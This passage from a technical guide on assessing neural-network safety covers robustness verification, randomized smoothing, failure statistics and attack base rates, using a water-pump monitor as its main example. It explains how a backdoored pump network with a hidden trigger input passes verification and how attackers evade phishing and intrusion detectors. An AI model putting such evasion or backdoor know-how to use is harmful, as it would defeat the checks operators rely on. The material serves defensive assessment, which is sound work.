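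In a plant, this drawback would include extra false alarms. The protection is also still far from complete. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who built the network in the first row, call the problem "still unsolved" in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. An attacker can make even that network misclassify about one small photo in four. None of these figures applies directly to the forwarder's camera or the pump, so the owner has to test the network in use.

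### Bound propagation by hand

Programs that prove robustness, called verifiers, usually work with ranges of values instead of single inputs. They calculate how much each neuron's output can change when the inputs vary within their limits, and carry these bounds through the network to its final output.

A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to work through on paper. Each neuron computes a sum and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on 0 if it is not:

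h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), z = h₁ − h₂ − 1.4.

The network gives a warning if z is above 0. With a vibration reading x₁ of 2 and a temperature reading x₂ of 1, h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and z is 0.6, so the warning appears. Can an attacker remove the warning by changing each reading by at most 0.1?

The vibration now lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and the temperature between 0.9 and 1.1. This puts h₁ between 2.8 and 3.2 and h₂ between 0.8 and 1.2. So z is at least 2.8 − 1.2 − 1.4 = 0.2, which is still above 0. This short calculation covers every pair of readings in the range, including those no tester would think to try.

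With ε = 0.2, the same method gives a lower bound of 2.6 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −0.2, which proves nothing either way. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the smallest h₁, which needs a vibration of 1.8, with the largest h₂, which needs a vibration of 2.2. Better verifiers avoid this by carrying formulas forward instead of numbers. Both sums stay positive throughout the range, so

z = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 1.4 = 2x₂ − 1.4.

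The vibration cancels out, so the lowest z is 2 × 0.8 − 1.4 = 0.2 and the warning is safe after all. Simple ranges can prove robustness only for changes below 0.15, while the formula proves it for any change below 0.3. At 0.3, an attacker can lower the temperature to 0.7 and remove the warning.

Larger networks are harder to verify because many neurons can switch between passing on their sum and passing on 0 within the permitted input range. The verifier can bound such a neuron's output between two straight lines, which loses some precision, or split the problem into two cases. Splitting on n such neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Modern verifiers therefore start with straight lines and split only where the resulting bounds are too loose, a method called branch and bound.

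### A property of a collision-avoidance system

Verifiers can also prove properties that cover a whole region of inputs, not only small changes to one input. The best-known examples come from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs describing the positions and motion of two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five possible advisories, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

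A simplified property might require that the network never advise "no turn needed" when another aircraft is 500 to 600 metres ahead and flying straight towards this one. Engineers write the situation as a lower and an upper limit on each input:

lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for i = 1 to 5.

The verifier then searches for an input within these limits that gives "no turn needed" the lowest score. If it finds one, the engineers have a dangerous situation to examine. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every combination of distance, angle, heading and speed within the limits.

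*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results. The competition tested four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for 186 problems in total. Three verifiers solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. When researchers first tried to verify these properties, some took days and others never finished.

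The pump's owner can do a similar check by hand. Suppose the two-input network must warn whenever vibration is at least 2.5 and temperature is at least 1. Both weights are positive, so the score is lowest at those two values, where z = 1.5 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 1 − 3 = 1.55 and the score is 0.82. This is above the threshold of 0.6, so the network also warns at all higher readings.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

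The competition's main track had 3,373 problems on networks with between about 100 and 138 million weights. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding tool in two months, solved 3,108 without a known error.

The total conceals large differences between tasks. These are the winner's results on six of them:

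| Task | Weights per network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power flow in an electricity grid | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
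| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier solved all 18 problems on the largest network, some of which allowed changes to only one pixel, but left more than a third of the problems on the small transformers unsolved. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines. The verifier produced no proofs for the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly +1 or −1.

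The aircraft part task is closest to the pump because its networks predict wear from sensor readings over time. The properties cover changes of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 of the readings, and also require the predicted life to move in the right direction when the readings worsen. Seven verifiers solved all 62 problems. The owner of a small network that monitors a machine therefore has little reason to rely on attack tests alone.

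One set of image networks in the competition was trained in a way designed to make proofs easier. For CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8/255, the most provably robust of them classified 57.19% of unaltered test images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 35.49%, which is the share of test images for which a verifier proved that no such change would alter the network's correct answer. The best attack-tested network on the leaderboard scores far higher on both unaltered and altered images, but its robustness has not been proved.

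For images, the gap comes mostly from the lower accuracy of networks that can be proven robust, rather than from pessimistic proofs. One older network on RobustBench has an attacked accuracy of 32.64%, close to its provable accuracy of 32.24%, but its accuracy on unmodified images is only 44.73%.

Verifiers are software and have bugs too. The winner gave one wrong answer, NeuralSAT gave 94, and an unfinished tool called Agate gave 955, counting missing counterexamples. The organisers can detect a false proof when another tool produces a valid counterexample or when they already know the right answer. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. The designers of that task had removed most images with known counterexamples, so false proofs could easily go unnoticed. An assessor should ask for the same result from two independently written verifiers.

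### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for networks that are too large or complicated for a verifier. It changes how the network is used and does not require analysing the weights. The computer makes many copies of each input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs the network on all the copies and takes the most common answer.

Let pA be the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up. No change with an ℓ₂ distance below

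R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the combined answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values are 2.33 and −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The formula works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. A change of length d moves the cloud by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, that lowers the leading answer's probability from Φ(2.33) to Φ(2.33 − d/σ) and raises the runner-up's from Φ(−2.33) to Φ(−2.33 + d/σ). The two probabilities become equal when d/σ is 2.33, or when d is 1.16.

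The protection this gives depends on the number of inputs. On the five-input pump network, an attacker could change one reading by almost 1.16 standard deviations, or all five by 0.52 each, without affecting the answer. In a colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, the same R spread over three million values allows a change of only 0.0007 each, less than a fifth of one brightness step.

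The method needs a lot of computation because it has to estimate pA. If all the noisy copies give the same answer, it takes 688 of them to establish with 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 0.99. This is manageable for a pump that takes one reading a minute, but a camera that takes ten images a second would need 6,880 runs of the network every second. Increasing the number of unanimous copies to 100,000 raises R only from 1.16 to about 1.9.

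The method also reduces accuracy, because the noise hides real detail along with the manipulation. With σ = 0.5, an image whose brightness runs from 0 to 1 is very grainy, and a distant person may disappear in the grain. Less noise preserves more detail but gives a smaller R. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, since it comes from a sample. It applies only to the combined answer, so an owner who switches off the noisy copies to save time loses the guarantee.

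### What the guarantees leave out

A guarantee covers only the kind of change it is defined for. The patterned jacket changes a small part of the forwarder's image by far more than 8/255, so a proof for that limit does not cover it. The proof also does not cover a camera that has slipped in its mounting, because moving the picture sideways can completely change many brightness values.

Some researchers define more realistic changes. One VNN-COMP task concerns an indoor robot whose camera moves slightly. The winner proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six, but the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Vibration on a forest track would constantly exceed that. Another task covers slanted handwritten digits. A second network generates the slanted images, so the proofs apply only to slants that this network can produce.

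A robustness proof usually covers only what happens after data reaches the network's inputs. If an intruder holds the vibration reading at its normal value, even a perfectly robust network will report that a failing pump is healthy, because that is the correct answer for the reading it receives. A stuck sensor can have the same effect. The proof also doesn't cover preprocessing mistakes, such as the missing division by 255, unless the engineers include that code in the model they verify. They should do so where possible and check the sensors separately.

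Rounding by the computer can also invalidate a proof, because many verifiers don't account for it. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore produce slightly different scores, and an input very close to the threshold may trigger a warning on only one of them.

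Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's earlier rules allowed counterexamples to exceed the limits slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another disproved it, and both answers counted as correct. In 2026 the inputs had to stay exactly within the limits, and the organisers ran every counterexample in the same software. An owner can reduce the problem by proving a margin, for example that z stays above 0.01 instead of 0. Engineers who store the weights at lower precision to fit a small onboard computer should verify that version, since it is a different network.

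A poisoned network can pass verification too. The backdoored pump network had a third input, x₃, which was 1 when a valve reported a rare status code and had a weight of −3. Suppose the engineers verify that the network warns whenever vibration is at least 2.5 and temperature at least 1, but fix x₃ at its usual value of 0. The lowest score is 0.82, as in the clean network, and the property holds. With x₃ at 1, the lowest score is 0.19. A verifier would find this at once if x₃ could vary, so the engineers should let every input take all the values that the equipment can produce. This is practical for a few sensors but rarely for images, where the trigger could be any small pattern.

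### Whether a harmful input exists, and how many there are

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that a yes-or-no answer about robustness is often the wrong goal. Hardly any useful network is robust to every small change to every input, and practical applications accept some risk. They prefer to estimate the proportion of possible changes that lead to a wrong answer, and show that it is below an acceptable limit.

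Testing with random changes is reasonable for sensor noise and mud on a lens. If one in a million small changes makes the network miss a failing pump, random noise on one reading a minute would take about two years on average to produce such a change. An attacker would search for one, so for attacks the assessor still needs a proof or a determined attempt to break the network.

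## Estimating how often a network fails without an attacker

When nobody interferes with the pump network, its readings depend on the weather, the town's demand for water and the condition of the pump, so assessors can estimate how often the network will fail by testing it on inputs similar to those it receives in use. Engineers developed most of the statistical methods for conventional safety equipment. The same methods work for neural networks, but it is harder to find out which inputs a network will receive and what the correct outputs are.

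### Probability of failure on demand

A pressure switch that protects a pump may wait for years before the pressure rises too far. What matters is the probability that it fails to act at that moment, which engineers call the probability of failure on demand (PFD). IEC 61508, an international standard for the functional safety of electronic equipment, uses this probability to define four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that must act more than once a year, or continuously, it uses the frequency of dangerous failures per hour instead. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives these bands:

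| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A function that fails once in 500 demands falls in the SIL 2 band, but to qualify for SIL 2 it must also meet the standard's requirements for the design and the development process. SILs are unrelated to the security levels SL 1 to SL 4 of IEC 62443, which describe the attackers that a zone should withstand.

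The estimate has to cover every step from the danger to the response, including what people do. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to take the right action in a well-designed system, and 0.01 as the best achievable. If the pump network misses one failing bearing in 1,000 and the operator mishandles one warning in ten, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.999 × 0.9, or about 0.101. If the network missed only one in 10,000, the probability would still be about 0.100.

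### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose testers run n independent demands and see no failures. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. They can reject any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. To show that the failure probability is below p, they therefore need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If a network has no failures in n trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Showing that the probability is at most 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the testers need about 47,000 in total.

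Showing that a system is just inside the SIL 1 band takes 30 demands without a failure, and SIL 4 takes 30,000. For continuous operation, SIL 1 takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years, and SIL 4 takes 34,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, but another acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

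For the pump, the time needed to collect enough data depends on the kind of error. The plant produces 30,000 normal readings in three weeks, which engineers can use to estimate the rate of false alarms. But it has only two breakdowns a year, so collecting 30,000 of them to estimate the rate of missed breakdowns would take 15,000 years.

Even the three weeks may be too optimistic, because readings taken a minute apart are nearly identical. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 related observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. A common rough correction for tests that come in groups is

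effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ the correlation between them. If the forwarder takes 30,000 images on 100 drives, with 300 per drive and a correlation of 0.1, they are worth only about 970 independent images. A clean result would then support a claim of about 1 in 320 instead of 1 in 10,000.

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), took the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths at the benchmark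 rate. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a fatal crash, which ruled out only death rates more than 200 times the benchmark.

Test driving is more useful for harms that happen more often. Reported injuries occur about 70 times as often as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. All these figures also hold only if neither the car nor its use changes, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in an exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A software update changes the car, so the manufacturer must either start counting miles again or justify counting the old ones.

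In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a much stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so seeing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

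Correcting faults as they appear does not avoid the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would take 340,000 years.

In their calculations, testing is practical only when a system receives inputs much more slowly than a computer can test them. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test one in a tenth of a second, reaching the same target takes 1.3 years. The pump network is also slow in use and quick to test, so engineers could replay thousands of recorded breakdowns in an afternoon, but they lack the recordings. Simulated breakdowns would help only as far as the simulation matches real bearings.

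### Weighting errors by use

A random test set gives the right failure rate only if its inputs occur as often as they do in use. The probability distribution of those inputs is the operational profile. If assessors divide the inputs into situations, the overall error rate is

λ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₘeₘ,

where pᵢ is the probability that an input belongs to situation i and eᵢ is the network's error rate there. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines the failure probability of a learned model in essentially the same way. Here is an invented example for the pump:

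| Situation | Share of readings | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Starting and stopping | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| After a power cut | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.00200 |
| All readings | 1.00 | | 0.00218 |

The network gets about one reading in 460 wrong. The 1% of readings that follow a power cut account for 92% of the errors. Testers who picked 300 readings at random would expect three to follow a power cut, and would have an even chance of seeing no errors.

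An attacker doesn't have to follow the operational profile. If an attacker can cut the power before tampering with the pump, the network's error rate is 0.2, about 90 times the overall rate of 0.00218. An attacker who also chose the readings could push the error rate close to 1. The overall rate is therefore useful for planning maintenance but almost useless for assessing security.

The shares are estimates too, and a short log can make them very uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) therefore uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range for each share. If a situation appears m times in a log of M demands, its share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number that sets the degree of caution. Suppose the pump's log has 100 independent readings, with 90, 9 and 1 in the three situations, and s is 2. The share after a power cut then lies between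 1% and 3%, and the overall error rate between 0.0021 and 0.0061. A situation that never appears in the log would still get a share of up to 2%.

Logs also need to record what kind of error occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a car's safety monitor makes two false alarms and two dangerous misses in 50,000 decisions. If the log showed only that there were four errors, an assessor could not tell how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad show that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously.

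They also point out that if a car brakes and no collision follows, nobody knows whether it had to brake. The pump presents the same difficulty. If an operator responds to a warning by switching to the standby pump, the bearing may never fail, and nobody can tell from the log whether the warning was right unless a mechanic opens the pump.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

Dividing inputs into three situations by hand is crude, because the error rate can vary within each one. The method that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021 uses thousands of small cells instead. Their main example is a network that labels points in a square, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. It has four steps:

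1. Find the smallest distance between two recorded points with different labels, here 0.004013, and make the cells slightly narrower. With a width of 0.004, the square has 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate how often each cell occurs in use. A program places a smooth hump over every recorded point, adds up the humps, and multiplies their height at the centre of the cell by the cell's area.
3. Estimate the error rate in each cell by running the network on random points there. The right label comes from recorded points in the same cell. If there are none, the program takes the majority of the network's own answers. If recorded points in one cell disagree, it sets the error rate to 1.
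4. Multiply each cell's probability of use by its error rate and add up the products. The uncertainties of the separate estimates give an upper limit for the total.

The estimated error rate was 0.004891, with a 97.5% upper limit of 0.004899. Without weighting the cells by use, the average was lower, at 0.002982, because the network made most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where the two labels met and points were most common.

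The network's error rate on ordinary test points was 0.0180, almost four times the estimate. If those points were typical of use, the two figures should differ only by chance. One possible reason for the gap is that the method labels empty cells using the network's own outputs, so a network that is consistently wrong there counts as right. The upper limit allows for the limited number of samples but not for this error, so it looks more precise than it is.

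The method relies on six assumptions, any of which could fail at the waterworks:

| Assumption | How it could fail for the pump |
|---|---|
| A minimum distance separates inputs with different right answers, and the data reveal it | The same readings precede a breakdown one day and nothing the next |
| Every input in a small cell has the same right answer | Too few recorded breakdowns make the cells too wide |
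| The recorded data match real use | Engineers collected equal numbers of healthy and failing pumps for training |
| The network does better than random guessing in every cell | It misses every failure at very low flow |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | A sensor rounds its readings, so they pile up at one edge |
| The estimates for use and error are independent | One badly calibrated sensor distorts many of them together |

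The number of cells is an even greater obstacle. With 250 divisions for each of its five sensors, the pump network would have almost a trillion cells. A small picture of a handwritten numeral has 784 pixels, and dividing each one the same way would produce a number of cells about 1,880 digits long. Most of these cells would contain meaningless patterns that no camera will record.

Zhao and colleagues therefore used another network to compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, divided that smaller space into cells, and tested only the cells that seemed most common. For CIFAR-10 photographs, they tested 23,000 cells at 6.74 seconds each, or 43 hours in total. The estimated error rate was 23%, compared with 8.5% on ordinary test photographs, because small changes to the images often caused errors. The estimate had no upper limit, and it depends on whether the compressed numbers keep the details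 that matter.

### Robots and language models

In the fuller version of the method, Dong and colleagues sample cells at random and calculate a weighted average, which gives an upper limit for images too. This adds a seventh assumption, that the choice of cells causes most of the uncertainty and the error in each cell's estimate is negligible.

They also connected the result to physical harm by tracing how a wrong label could lead a simulated underwater robot, which inspects pipes and cables, too close to an object. They then used a fault tree, which resembles an attack tree but contains equipment failures, to work out how often the network could be wrong before the risk became unacceptable. They proposed human divers and remote operators as the benchmark, but noted that data on how often people fail at this work may be lacking.

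A second trial used a real ground robot that recognised five traffic signs. Training on manipulated images had lowered the underwater robot's estimated error rate, but the same kind of training reduced the ground robot's average precision, a measure of how well it detects signs, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make a network less reliable overall, even if it resists manipulation better.

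More recent work applies operational profiles to language models. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, estimate the chance that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure. In their tests, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine questions from the easier set for every one from the harder set would get correct answers 87% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix 59% of the time. The chance of ten correct answers in a row would be about 26% for the first user and 0.5% for the second.

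This calculation assumes that each question is independent of earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that their method does not suit agents with memory, because an early mistake can affect everything that follows. It is also less clear what counts as a cell when the input is text. Zhao cites an experiment in which an older model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in formatting. A waterworks that tests its maintenance assistant on one wording of each question may therefore learn little about the assistant's answers to other wordings.

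### When conditions drift

Drift can change either the weights or the error rates in the weighted sum. Suppose the pump's power supply becomes less reliable, so that readings after a power cut rise from 1% to 5% of all readings, while those from normal running fall to 86%. The overall error rate rises from 0.00218 to 0.0102, almost five times as high, even though the network is no worse in any one situation.

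In other cases the error rates themselves change. For example, a new impeller that runs more smoothly could lower the vibration readings enough to hide a failing bearing, just as an intruder could by falsifying them.

Engineers can detect a change in the mix of readings without knowing the right answers. If they expect 10 readings in 1,000 to follow a power cut and count 50, the mix has changed. A rise in missed failures takes longer to notice because engineers only learn of a miss when a pump breaks down. If the network starts to miss 20% of failures and the plant has two failures a year, the first miss will come after 2.5 years on average.

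A supplier can cause a similar change by replacing the model behind an online service. Zhao cites measurements showing substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. A reliability claim should therefore include the version tested, the conditions of use and the changes that would require a new assessment.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The pump network returns a score for any five numbers, including combinations that no working pump could produce. It has no output that flags inputs unlike its training data, so engineers have to add a check for them.

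Checking each sensor's range is not enough. Suppose vibration x₁ and bearing temperature x₂ normally rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. A useful measure of how unusual a pair of readings is, the squared Mahalanobis distance, takes this into account:

D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

If both readings are two standard deviations above normal, D² is about 4. If vibration is two standard deviations above normal and temperature is two below, D² is 80, although each reading is still within its usual range. The two-input network would score the second pair at 0.17 and give no warning. The large distance shows that something is wrong, perhaps a broken temperature sensor that is keeping a failing bearing from being detected.

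Engineers then have to choose a limit for D². If normal readings follow a bell curve, one in 1,000 has a D² above 13.8. At one reading a minute, that limit would produce about ten false alerts a week. A higher limit would produce fewer false alerts but miss more faults.

Comparing pixel values is a poor way to judge whether two pictures show similar things, so image systems usually compare the values inside the network's later layers. This can fail if the network has not learned to distinguish the new object from a familiar one. The forwarder's network might produce almost the same values for a person under a tarpaulin as for a pile of logs. The check also offers limited protection against attackers, who can choose false readings that look familiar.

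The machine also needs a safe response to an alert. In their hazard analysis, Dong and colleagues have the underwater robot keep the maximum safe distance when it is uncertain. The forwarder could stop, but the pump may have to keep running because the town needs water.

### Overconfident outputs

A score of 0.9 is useful to an operator if about 90% of pumps with that score fail. Engineers call a network well calibrated if its scores match actual failure rates in this way. If 200 pumps got a score near 0.9 and only 140 of them failed, the right figure would be 0.7, and an operator who trusted the score would be too sure that a pump was going to fail.

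Training can encourage this. For the failing pump in the toy example, z is 0.8, the score is 0.69 and the penalty is 0.37. Tripling the weights and the constant adds no information about pumps, but it raises z to 2.4 and the score to 0.92, and lowers the penalty to 0.09. Once the network puts all its training records on the right side of 0.5, training can keep lowering the penalty just by making the weights larger.

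A common correction, temperature scaling, divides z by a constant that engineers choose using records kept out of training. Dividing by 3 would bring this score back to 0.69. The correction works only in conditions like those in the records, and it helps little with extreme inputs. If a damaged cable makes vibration appear ten standard deviations too high, the original toy network gives a score of 0.999997, even though such a reading should prompt an engineer to check the cable.

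The equivalent problem with language models is a wrong answer that sounds right. Zhao describes a study of three model families. Versions trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but they also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. People checking the answers missed some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions. A waterworks that relies on staff to check its assistant's answers should therefore measure how many mistakes they catch.

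### Random hardware faults

A network can also fail because the computer it runs on fails. Butler and Finelli list wear, breakage, electromagnetic fields and alpha particles among the causes of physical faults. These faults can appear at any time, whereas a mistake in the weights is present from the start.

For simple safety equipment, engineers estimate the effect from the rate of dangerous faults and the time between tests. If a hidden fault is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, it remains unnoticed for half the interval on average, so

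PFD ≈ rate of dangerous faults × test interval / 2.

If a pressure switch develops such a fault once in 100 years and a mechanic tests it every year, its PFD is 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. If the mechanic tests it every five years, the PFD rises to 0.025 and the switch drops to the SIL 1 band.

Faults that are rare on one machine can be common across a fleet. If a forwarder's computer has one dangerous fault per million hours, a single machine running continuously would average one every 114 years, but 500 machines would average more than four a year. Some faults stop the computer, which the brake controller can detect, but a flipped bit in memory may leave the computer running with a wrong weight. A random flip in a 16-bit weight has a one in 16 chance of hitting the highest exponent bit, which an attacker would choose.

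The usual protection is a second computer. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unavailable when needed, and they fail independently, the chance that both are unavailable is 1 in a million. A shared power supply would make that chance much higher. If both computers run the same network, they give the same wrong answers, so the pair still gets 0.218% of readings wrong.

Using two different networks may help, but assessors cannot simply multiply their error rates, because the networks may not fail independently. Two networks trained on the same pump records may both miss a kind of failure that the records do not contain. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to separately written programs, arguing that nobody could show by experiment that the programs failed independently at the very low rates required.

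## From evidence to likelihoods and risk scores

Once assessors know which attacks could work, they have to estimate how likely each one is and combine that with the harm it would do. Logs and repeated tests help them estimate the likelihood of ordinary failures. Attacks on neural networks have left far fewer records, so most scoring methods rely on expert judgement, laboratory results or both.

### Attacks on networks in use

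Researchers wrote more than 2,300 papers on attacks against machine learning in six years, according to *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021). Criminals seem to have made little use of this research. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients to craft an input.

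They then examined a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022, it could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found decades-old tricks that could still fool the detector.

This is compatible with MITRE's "Realized" grade for evasion. Real attackers do evade neural networks, but apparently through guesswork and expertise. Plant operators should therefore test crude manipulations first, such as the constant sensor values that defeated three of the four detectors in Erba and Tippenhauer's experiments.

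Skill can matter more than computing power, even in a contest designed for machine-learning attacks. In 2021, teams competed to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The first-place team used 320 queries and the third-place team used 608, and both relied only on their own expertise. The first-place team was the last to submit a solution and the third-place team was the first, so query count is a poor measure of how much work an attack takes.

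The evidence has not grown much since then. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and reports no new search. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove their claim.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) selects eight examples from MITRE's case studies and well-known papers on supposedly practical attacks. Several were academic demonstrations that a real attacker would have had little reason to carry out. One of the more serious examples concerned the antivirus product Cylance. Its list of trusted software could be extracted, and malicious files containing text from the list passed as harmless. Outsiders reported the flaw to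 the company, and criminals may never have exploited it.

They found no example of a poisoning attack by someone with limited knowledge of the network, but they had excluded attacks carried out entirely by hand, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages. That exclusion makes sense in a study of automated attacks, but in a risk assessment it would leave out the kind of attack that Apruzzese and colleagues consider most common.

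### Why the record is thin

The small number of reports does not necessarily mean that attacks are rare. In a survey of 28 companies that Raff and colleagues cite, only six were ready to assign staff to making their models resistant to attack. Anderson mentions a survey, possibly the same one, in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. Such organisations would probably also struggle to recognise an attack.

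An intruder who silences a pump warning leaves behind a broken bearing that looks like ordinary wear. The waterworks might never investigate, or might not publish what it finds. An incident database that depends on public reports would then have no record of the attack.

The arithmetic for tests without failures shows how much this matters. Suppose 10,000 networks run for a year and nobody reports a gradient attack on any of them. If every attack comes to light, the rate is at most 3 per 10,000 networks a year, with 95% confidence. If only a fraction d of attacks come to light, the limit is

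3 / (10,000 × d).

With d = 0.02, it rises to 150 per 10,000, or 1.5% a year. Nobody knows d, so an empty database cannot justify a likelihood of zero, though it is a reason for some scepticism about an assessment that ranks gradient attacks above stolen passwords.

### Break-ins are more common and becoming cheaper

Many attacks on a neural network begin with an ordinary break-in, for which there are better records. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through an application exposed to the internet, phishing, misuse of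 a valid account or a flaw in a remote service. An assessor can check whether a plant is vulnerable to each of these.

A count of incidents becomes a base rate only when divided by the number of organisations at risk. If the 200 incidents happened among 2,000 organisations, the average rate would be 10% a year, but among 20,000 it would be 1%. The published count does not include that number, and the organisations' defences also differ greatly.

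The rate is probably rising too. In November 2026, the NCSC reported a rise since September in attacks that used autonomous tools built for security testing. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the tools mostly look for exposed systems and try weak passwords, so the intruders did not need new vulnerabilities. But the tools can find in minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) adds that attackers combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. This fits the NCSC's 2025 forecast that most groups would reuse commercial and open models.

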